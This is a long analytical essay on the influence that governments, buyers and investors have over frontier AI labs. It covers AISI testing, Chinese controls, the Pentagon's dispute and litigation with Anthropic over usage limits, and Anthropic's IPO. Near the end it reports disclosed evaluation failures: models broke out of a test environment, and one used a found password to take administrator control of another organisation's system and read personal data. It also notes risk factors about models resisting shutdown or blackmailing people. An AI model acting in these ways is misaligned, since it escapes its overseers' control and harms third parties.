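UK AISI has no legal right to see an unreleased model. In May 2026, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that AISI had nonetheless tested Anthropic's Mythos directly, while the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. OpenAI had by then offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber.

A lab has good reasons to let AISI test its models. It gets a skilled outside test and risks little, because AISI can't block the release. AISI can still influence the release if its testers find a flaw that the lab wants to fix. Labs could stop inviting AISI if it used its results to embarrass them. The Commission has been able to demand access since August, so it depends less on labs' goodwill, but it still needs staff who can run such tests well.

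The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. AISI still works by agreement.

### China's control over its own labs

China's government can veto the public release of generative AI services, a power that neither the US nor the UK government has by statute. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 such services by the end of 2024. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies should check that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Many of the forbidden questions are political, so the test does little to measure whether a model could help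 someone build a weapon or attack a network.

The 2023 rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so a lab can train a model or use it internally without registering it. The state has more influence over training through chips. Officials have held back imports of Nvidia's H200 and pressed companies to use Chinese processors. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, encouraged by the authorities, had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips. It ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia's chips for training. The model came out later than planned. If the report is right, a government's industrial policy delayed a frontier training run, though nobody intended to slow AI development.

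### States without a frontier lab

Most governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders but can't make a foreign lab keep serving them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls these dependent states and cites an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, and that all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries.

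The June export order showed states that depend on foreign AI that they could lose access to it. Customers in allied countries who lost Fable 5 usually had no contractual remedy. Ordinary plans for replacing a failed supplier didn't fit, because the company that sold them access had not failed. The producing state also gains leverage if it restores access selectively, because it can ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates got American support for a five-gigawatt AI campus and accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

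Britain is exposed even though it is rich and has strong researchers. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing, and its capacity grew about tenfold within a year. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws roughly 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. DeepMind is in London but belongs to Alphabet, so Woodward and Rogoyski don't count it as a British frontier lab.

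They consider it unrealistic for such states to train their own frontier models. Instead, they recommend combining guaranteed access to foreign models, domestic servers that can run open-weight models, and computing shared between countries. They also want more spending on skilled people and basic cybersecurity.

### How well the remedies would work

Domestic servers with a stored open-weight model would have helped most in June, because no foreign government can switch off a copy that a state already has. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which seems about right for a modest service. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, recommends at least 64 accelerators to run its open-weight model Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 each, so the hardware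 for one copy costs roughly $2 million to $3 million. For $100 million, a state could buy the hardware for about 30 to 50 copies, before paying for staff and electricity. This would cover critical government work but not a whole economy.

The fallback would also be weaker in cybersecurity, the field that most worries Woodward and Rogoyski. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best closed models achieved the most serious result, running code of their own choosing, on about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed every step once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so customers would see a smaller gap. Much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and deciding which flaws to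 patch first, doesn't require the best model.

A state can't count on getting a newer model when the one it has stored becomes outdated. The Chinese government could stop its labs from publishing their next models. The US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July, and nearly 180 founders and companies wrote to oppose them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to download the weights while they lawfully can.

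A country that builds data centres at home can still depend on the United States. About 70% of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A closed American model running on a server in Paris would still be subject to American export law.

Guaranteed access is the least convincing remedy on the list. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies, but they also describe how Europe built its own satellite navigation system because it could not fully trust American assurances about GPS. A promise is more believable from a government that would lose something by breaking it. The Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC, but most countries have nothing comparable to withhold. They could bargain as a group, as Emerson's account of dependence suggests, if they could resist making separate deals.

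The June order may be an exception. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a government that has used such a power once to use it again, and they cite Washington's new reviews of unreleased models as a sign of a pattern. No second order is known, which is slight evidence against their view. Keeping a second supplier and testing the switch in advance is still a fairly cheap precaution for a hospital or power company. Two American suppliers would protect it from an order against one lab, but not from an order that covered every American lab.

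## Can large customers change how models are built and used?

A buyer that cannot regulate a lab can still refuse to buy from it, or buy only on certain terms. Labs compete for large customers such as ministries and banks, and these customers often get their own terms for data and permitted uses, but they have rarely changed the model that everyone else gets.

### What a buyer can demand

A bank that buys access to a model can ask the lab to delete its employees' prompts after 30 days, or never to train on them. A large customer can also ask for exceptions to the lab's own terms, usually a usage policy that forbids certain applications. Contract terms of either kind don't normally change the model itself.

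Buyers can also demand security checks and audits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for classified work. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also test each new version of Claude before anyone uses it in operations. Testing lets a buyer keep a bad model out of its own systems, but the buyer sees how the model behaves and very little of how the lab trained it.

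Any buyer can switch to a rival lab, or threaten to. An organisation can also keep an exclusion list of suppliers it won't buy from. A government can require its contractors to follow its list too, which can hurt a lab far more than losing one contract.

| Tool | Effect on use | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Data terms | Limit what the lab may keep or read | Keep that customer's data out of training |
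| Usage terms | Widen or narrow what the customer may do | None, unless the lab retrains the model to match |
| Security and audit demands | Can delay or block a model in the buyer's own systems | Usually none |
| Exclusion list | Removes the lab from the buyer's systems, and sometimes its contractors' | Only if the lab changes its model to get off the list |
| Switching to a rival | Moves the buyer's work to another model | Only if many customers leave for the same reason |
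| Ordering a special version | Gives the buyer a model with different refusals | Direct, but only for that version |

Anthropic built Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, for national security agencies and said in June 2025 that it refuses less often than ordinary Claude when handling classified material. A procurement rule can also affect how a model is trained if it specifies how the model must behave. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. No lab appears to have announced that it retrained a model to comply.

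### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling. Spread evenly over two years, the maximum would be $100 million a year, about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one. The military policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had deployed it.

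In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that surveillance law was out of date. For instance, American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine such records on a scale that human analysts could not. A promise to obey existing law would therefore not have resolved his objection to surveillance.

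The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. If so, that was a bad offer, because no military wants to call a supplier for permission during an attack. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more generally that a vendor that can withhold critical technology or set conditions on access to it creates an operational risk, even if it never intends sabotage.

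On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. When he met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors, and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause.

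Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon or its affiliates, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

### The directives of February 2026

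On 26 February, Amodei wrote publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

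Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell to the military and rent servers to Anthropic. Before the order, the Pentagon and Anthropic both had good alternatives to a deal, which bargaining theory calls outside options. Anthropic could do without the contract and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. The order made Anthropic's outside option much worse by threatening its business with everyone else.

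Other agencies, including the State Department, the Treasury and NASA, complied within about a week by cutting off Claude. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, also removed Anthropic from its list of approved suppliers, according to Mondaq.

The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's models still supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

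### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. One of them requires challenges to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places, according to the law firm Jones Walker. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
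| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2 to 1, 25 September |

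In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case went on, and in August she rejected the first designation on several grounds. She wrote that the law was aimed at covert acts such as hiding malicious code, while Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic had a secret way into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Hegseth had not explained why a milder step, such as buying from another supplier, would not be enough.

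She also found that the government had violated the Constitution by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before acting and by punishing the company for its public criticism. Michael wrote in his memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic.

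A customer may choose its supplier, and Lin did not say that the Pentagon had to buy Claude. But she treated the blacklisting as an exercise of the government's power as a sovereign. A bank that dislikes Anthropic's terms can cancel its contract, but it has no legal power to make its own suppliers boycott the company.

In April, the Washington court had already refused to suspend the second designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao worried that a model might behave unpredictably, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

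Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. He started from Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, and wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design a version that refused tasks the contract allowed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

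The majority read "otherwise manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, and training a model to refuse certain requests fits that description. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

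The majority agreed that Hegseth had skipped steps the law required. It called this a harmless error because a hearing would not have changed his decision, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused. The best-documented refusals came in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had worked with the agency to resolve them.

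Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic did not meet the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. (In the Clearinghouse's summary, she argues that it "did", which must be a slip, since that would be a reason to side with the majority.) At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

A good argument for her position is that courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and here those items include sabotage and the theft of data. The majority's reading is also too broad. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so under that reading the Pentagon could call any of them a supply chain risk. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly complains that the court turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government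 contractor.

The difference in wording explains most of the split between the courts, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling. But the courts also disagree about the facts. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the blacklisting. The majority found that the second designation resulted only from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its advocacy. Hegseth made both designations at the same time and on largely the same evidence, so the two findings are hard to reconcile.

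On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington court for a rehearing, including by all its judges. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to another appeals court, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

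For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but other agencies can still buy from Anthropic. Contractors must remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone who builds on Claude.

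### What rival labs accepted

Hegseth was right when he said he had other vendors. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

OpenAI also accepted "all lawful purposes", but it said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. Its models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safeguards. After criticism, OpenAI added clearer wording on the surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". Amodei was not a neutral judge, but OpenAI's weapons clause does depend on law and policy, and the government can change its own policy.

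In April The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose and to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If the report is right, a customer gained influence over a lab's safeguards as well as its usage policy, though only for the customer's own copy of the model.

Anthropic also made concessions. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic says it offered to drop everything except the two prohibitions. But Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Both accounts could be accurate, because the talks in which Anthropic made its concessions never produced a contract, and its older terms may still apply. There is no public sign that it has given up either prohibition.

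Anthropic lost some business because of the blacklisting. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures would affect them. The company feared losing several billion dollars of 2026 revenue if all the measures stayed in place, but Lin's injunction suspended the broadest ones within a month. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was still more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. The Pentagon showed that it could replace Anthropic and frighten its customers, but it did not get the terms it wanted.

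The Washington ruling may affect training more than the dispute did. Under the ruling, refusals that a lab trains into a model can now count as a supply chain risk. If it stands, a lab that wants military contracts has a reason to train a separate military model with as few refusals as possible.

### Commercial buyers

Commercial customers' best-documented success is in limiting the use of their data for training. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training on data that businesses sent through its API, unless they opted in. Sam Altman told CNBC two months later that customers clearly did not want OpenAI to train on their data, so it had changed its plans. JPMorgan Chase had restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT that February, and Samsung banned such tools in May after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. In August OpenAI launched a business version of ChatGPT and promised not to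 train on its customers' data.

Promises not to train on customers' data affect training slightly, because they remove some of the data available for it. Customers with contracts also get more protection than consumers do. In August 2025, Anthropic began training on consumers' chats unless they opted out, but it exempted business and government customers.

Apple has had more influence than most buyers. When it added ChatGPT to Siri in 2024, OpenAI agreed not to store requests from people who had not logged in to a ChatGPT account, and Apple hid those users' IP addresses. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next foundation models would be based on Gemini. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Google was building a custom model for Apple at a price of about $1 billion a year. Such a deal gives a customer direct influence over how a lab builds a model, but few companies can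 afford one, and it need not change the Gemini models that Google sells to everyone else.

Labs can also relax safeguards for one customer, as happened for the CDC. They change a general release in response to customers much less often, and in the clearest case the customers were individuals. OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days after many people complained. This fits Hopkins and colleagues' claim that individual consumers shape AI supply chains through their combined behaviour.

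No bank, software company or insurer is publicly known to have delayed a frontier model or made a lab retrain its general-purpose model. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 mattered only because the government acted on it. Insurers could in principle refuse to cover companies that use an unsafe model, but so far they have mostly tried to avoid AI risk altogether. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

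### Why the cases are few

Labs have many customers, and few of them matter much individually. Suppose a bank accounts for 1% of a lab's revenue and demands a safeguard that makes the model refuse slightly more requests. If the lab's other customers then buy 2% less, the lab loses

$$0.02 \times 99\% = 1.98\%$$

of its revenue, nearly twice what it would lose if the bank left. A change to the bank's own contract costs the lab almost nothing in other sales. This is probably why buyers win special terms so much more often than they change the model.

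Customers who can switch quickly also have less reason to complain. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that easy exit (leaving a supplier) tends to weaken voice (complaining to it). A software company that dislikes Claude's refusals can send its requests to another lab's model the same day, and Anthropic may never learn why.

Hopkins and colleagues note, however, that it can be expensive to switch models when an application is built around one model's quirks. Some military contractors ran into this problem in the spring, when they had to rework internal tools for drafting proposals and writing code. A customer that would struggle to switch has more reason to complain, but its threat to leave is less believable.

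Buyers also see little of the development work they might object to. Hopkins and colleagues write that users often have limited visibility into earlier stages of the supply chain. Even the Pentagon, which tested every version of Claude it used, could only compare the model's answers with the ones the Pentagon expected. A bank can ask for a lab's test results, but it won't usually know that a large training run has begun, and by the time it sees the model, pretraining is long over.

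Some commercial buyers may influence labs privately. Large contracts are confidential, and a lab that fixed a weakness because a bank threatened to leave would have little reason to say so. The shortage of public cases is therefore only moderate evidence that commercial buyers lack influence. Buyers also shape training without demanding anything, since labs can see which tasks customers pay for and train their next models to be better at them.

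### When a lab drops a customer

Labs can also have leverage over their customers, because they can stop selling to them. Cursor makes a code editor that lets programmers choose among models from several labs. After SpaceX, xAI's parent company, bought Cursor, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date.

Cursor had other models to offer, including those of its new owner, so losing OpenAI's would not shut it down. But programmers who preferred OpenAI's models would have a reason to leave, and OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex, so it could expect to win back some of the revenue it gave up. A lab that drops a bank can't recover revenue this way, so it is much easier for a lab to cut off a software company that competes with it.

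Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI would buy the company, which makes another coding tool. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice, while OpenAI's proposal gave Cursor about eleven weeks. A customer can ask for a longer notice period before signing, while the lab still wants its business.

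## What do investors get for their money?

Investors in a frontier lab usually wait years for a return and may find no buyer for their shares in the meantime, whereas a customer can leave within a day. Investors therefore ask for rights before they invest. Most of these rights protect their money, and few give them a say over how the lab trains or releases a model.

### What a contract can include

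Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young private companies, and the lenders who sometimes join them have six main tools.

- Board seats. Directors vote on budgets and can dismiss the chief executive. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital joined Anthropic's board in 2023, when her firm led a $450 million round.
- Votes on matters that go to shareholders, such as electing directors.
- Information, typically regular accounts and a yearly budget.
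- Consent rights. Venture investors can usually block a sale of the company, or the creation of new shares that would be paid before theirs.
- Staged payment. The investor promises a total and pays part of it only when the company meets a condition. Amazon's promise of up to $20 billion more for Anthropic, which AllMind AI described, works this way.
- Covenants, which are promises a borrower makes to a lender, for instance to keep its income above a set multiple of its debt payments.

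A consent right is a veto, but the protected matters don't usually include starting a training run or releasing a model. A director could raise either subject, but one director out of seven can only try to persuade the others.

A lab's own structure can also remove some of these rights. If founders hold a majority of the votes, other shareholders' votes have almost no effect. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the directors, so even a very large investor needs its agreement to get a board seat. A public-benefit purpose mainly affects lawsuits. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balanced profit against the public benefit if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic, the threshold was about 24,000 shares at its public offering price. But the directors are protected if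 they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and made a decision that at least some sensible people would approve. An investor who lost money because Anthropic delayed a dangerous model would therefore very probably lose such a lawsuit.

### The conditions on OpenAI's money

OpenAI's largest investors did attach conditions, and the best-documented ones concerned its corporate structure.

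| Round | Size and valuation | Known condition |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion at $157 billion | Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years |
| March 2025, led by SoftBank | Up to $40 billion at $300 billion | The total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025 |
| February and March 2026 | $122 billion at $852 billion | $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on further conditions |

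OpenAI's investors used to hold rights to a capped share of profits in a business controlled by a nonprofit. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, instead wanted ordinary shares in a company that could one day list on a stock exchange. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, two months before the deadline, and SoftBank paid its last $22.5 billion in December.

With $20 billion at stake, the deadline surely put pressure on OpenAI. It's harder to say how much SoftBank changed the outcome, because OpenAI also wanted a structure that would make it easier to raise money. The safety terms came from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who were not investors, and SoftBank still paid after those terms were set.

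Your AI Reference (2026) gives the size and valuation of the 2026 round. Amazon and OpenAI did not specify the conditions on Amazon's $35 billion when they announced the deal, but The Information reported that the conditions could include OpenAI listing on the stock market or achieving artificial general intelligence. OpenAI had not listed by early December 2026. If the report is right, Amazon offered OpenAI a reward for reaching a level of capability, whether or not the model was safe. SoftBank invested another $30 billion, payable in three instalments over the year. No published condition on these rounds required a safety test, a safeguard or a delay, though private agreements may contain other conditions.

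OpenAI also set terms for its investors. Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had asked them not to fund five rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. Altman later said under oath that there was no general ban, but that investors who received confidential information would lose access to it if they took more than a passive stake in a competitor. A company can ask for this only if many other investors want to buy its shares.

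### Pressure without instructions

No investor is publicly known to have ordered a frontier lab to release a model sooner or skip a test. The closest case is the campaign to bring Altman back in November 2023, which was about who ran OpenAI. But an investor may be able to influence a lab without giving orders if the lab will soon need to raise more money.

Anthropic ruled out Saudi money in 2024, according to CNBC, but by July 2025 it was considering investment from the Gulf states. In a memo to staff that WIRED published that month, Amodei wrote that the implicit promise of money in future rounds could give such investors "soft power" and make their requests harder to refuse. He had in mind requests to build large data centres in the region, which he opposed, and he planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to anything else. In February 2026, GIC, one of Singapore's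 sovereign wealth funds, co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in which MGX of Abu Dhabi also took part. Neither fund is publicly known to have asked for a change in how Anthropic trains or releases its models.

In the same month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, treats this as part of a pattern in which Anthropic loosened its commitments while its valuation rose. SaferAI, which grades labs' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, after the company replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic's valuation then rose by more than $900 billion. The two trends are decent evidence that investors didn't much mind the looser commitments. They don't show that investors asked for them, because Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast and would have raised its valuation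 anyway.

By late 2026 Anthropic had little need to please investors in order to raise its next round. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held more than nine-tenths of it, according to the prospectus figures that thezvi quotes. Its public offering and a private sale of shares alongside it brought in another $107 billion. Added to the money it still held in June, that makes about $239 billion, not counting what the company earned or spent in between.

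But Anthropic's commitments, mostly for compute, were nearly four times as large. It has to earn most of the difference from customers, so it is now under more pressure to increase revenue than to raise money. In Thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to build AI that builds better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors who bought shares on that basis would have reason to complain about a long pause, even if they can't vote to end it. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly write that investors can price in risk but more often reward speed.

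### Lenders to data-centre builders

Lenders normally have no votes. Their influence comes from covenants, and most of these bind the company that builds the data centre. A common one sets a minimum for the debt service coverage ratio:

$$\text{DSCR} = \frac{\text{income after running costs}}{\text{interest and repayments due}}$$

Suppose a builder earns \$150 million a year, after costs, from leasing a data centre to a lab, and must pay its lender \$120 million a year. Its ratio of income to debt payments is 1.25. If the loan requires at least 1.20, the builder breaks its covenant once its income falls below \$144 million, a drop of only 4%. The lender can then typically stop the owners from taking profits out and, if things get worse, take over the data centre.

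A builder with so little room for error will want a lease that the lab can't cancel. This is one reason labs sign contracts that oblige them to pay for years. Through those contracts, lenders make it more expensive for a lab to shrink, but they have no reason to object if a lab pauses training and keeps paying its rent.

Lenders can also delay a data centre. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl would not fund a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI, after lenders had pushed for stricter terms. Oracle said its developer had chosen another partner. The reported worry was about debt, not what OpenAI would train there.

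Anthropic borrows in its own name too. Thezvi reports that its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt, which is repaid after other debt, yields around 8.5%. Bondholders receive the same interest however good the next model is, but lose money if the company fails. In principle this should make them more cautious than shareholders, but no known covenant imposes a safety requirement.

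### What Anthropic's new shareholders bought

Anthropic sold about 980 million Class A shares to the public at $83 each, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous public offering, but the buyers got only about 5% of the company, which was valued at $1.5 trillion.

Buyers got one vote per share, but Anthropic warned that they can't swing a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote", as quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The founders hold 50.1% of the voting rights, and that percentage doesn't shrink if they sell their own shares or the company issues more. Anthropic also warned that the structure could hinder an unwanted merger or takeover offer, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says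 its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the founders keep this majority until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, and that Anthropic doesn't expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future.

Outsiders hold only part of the remaining 49.9%. Financial Express lists holdings for the seven founders that total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options and some shares that Dario Amodei votes on others' behalf but doesn't own.

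The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of pension funds and other large asset owners, opposes such arrangements. Its *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock* extended CII's policy of one vote per share to cover contracts and other mechanisms that have the same effect as special shares. The policy isn't binding, and many investors bought Anthropic shares anyway. The company had first offered the shares at $70 to $78. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less because of the company's public-benefit status. The final price shows that demand was strong, but nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same business with ordinary voting rights.

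Anthropic told investors that its mission could cost them money. The Straits Times quotes a warning that Anthropic's setup could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also said that to pursue its public benefit, it might delay or abandon opportunities. It added that pauses in training could postpone revenue.

The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They include the possibility that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common. Companies have a good legal reason to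 write them, since an investor who was warned of a problem will struggle to claim that the company hid it. The warnings are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic will give up profit for safety. Thezvi thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

Disclosure may be the most valuable thing public shareholders brought, and it benefits outsiders too. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* gives details of evaluation failures that Anthropic had not published before. Four models had reached real computer systems from a test environment, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them, an early version working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to become an administrator of another organisation's system. It then changed settings and accessed someone's personal data. A company that hides a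 material fact from buyers of its shares can be liable for their losses, so it has a stronger reason to be candid in a prospectus than in a blog post.

### Do markets punish caution?

Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, when Amodei announced the training delay, even though people in the industry often worry that investors will punish a lab that slows down. WPXI reported that the shares gained $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45. Across roughly 18 billion shares, that gain added about $260 billion to the company's value.

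Investors evidently didn't flee, but the rise has several other possible explanations. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to some of them at the close that day, and funds that copy those indexes had to buy. Tech Trenches notes that the shares were up only about 7% in the morning. More than half of the rise came later, as we would expect if index funds bought towards the close. But MSCI had announced the change more than a week earlier, so traders had time to buy ahead of the funds. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 index in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Index buying probably explains some of the rise, but probably not all of it.

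Buyers also knew about part of the delay when they paid $83, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. On 30 November they learned that the delay would last at least six weeks, that Anthropic might extend it, and that Amodei wanted a law to slow every frontier lab. They also learned that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some of the lost time, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out.

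The shares were recovering before the essay appeared. *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports a first trade at $111.50 and a low of $73.85 on 25 November. By the 27th they had closed at $91.88, 24% above that low, and on 3 December they rose another 8.3%.

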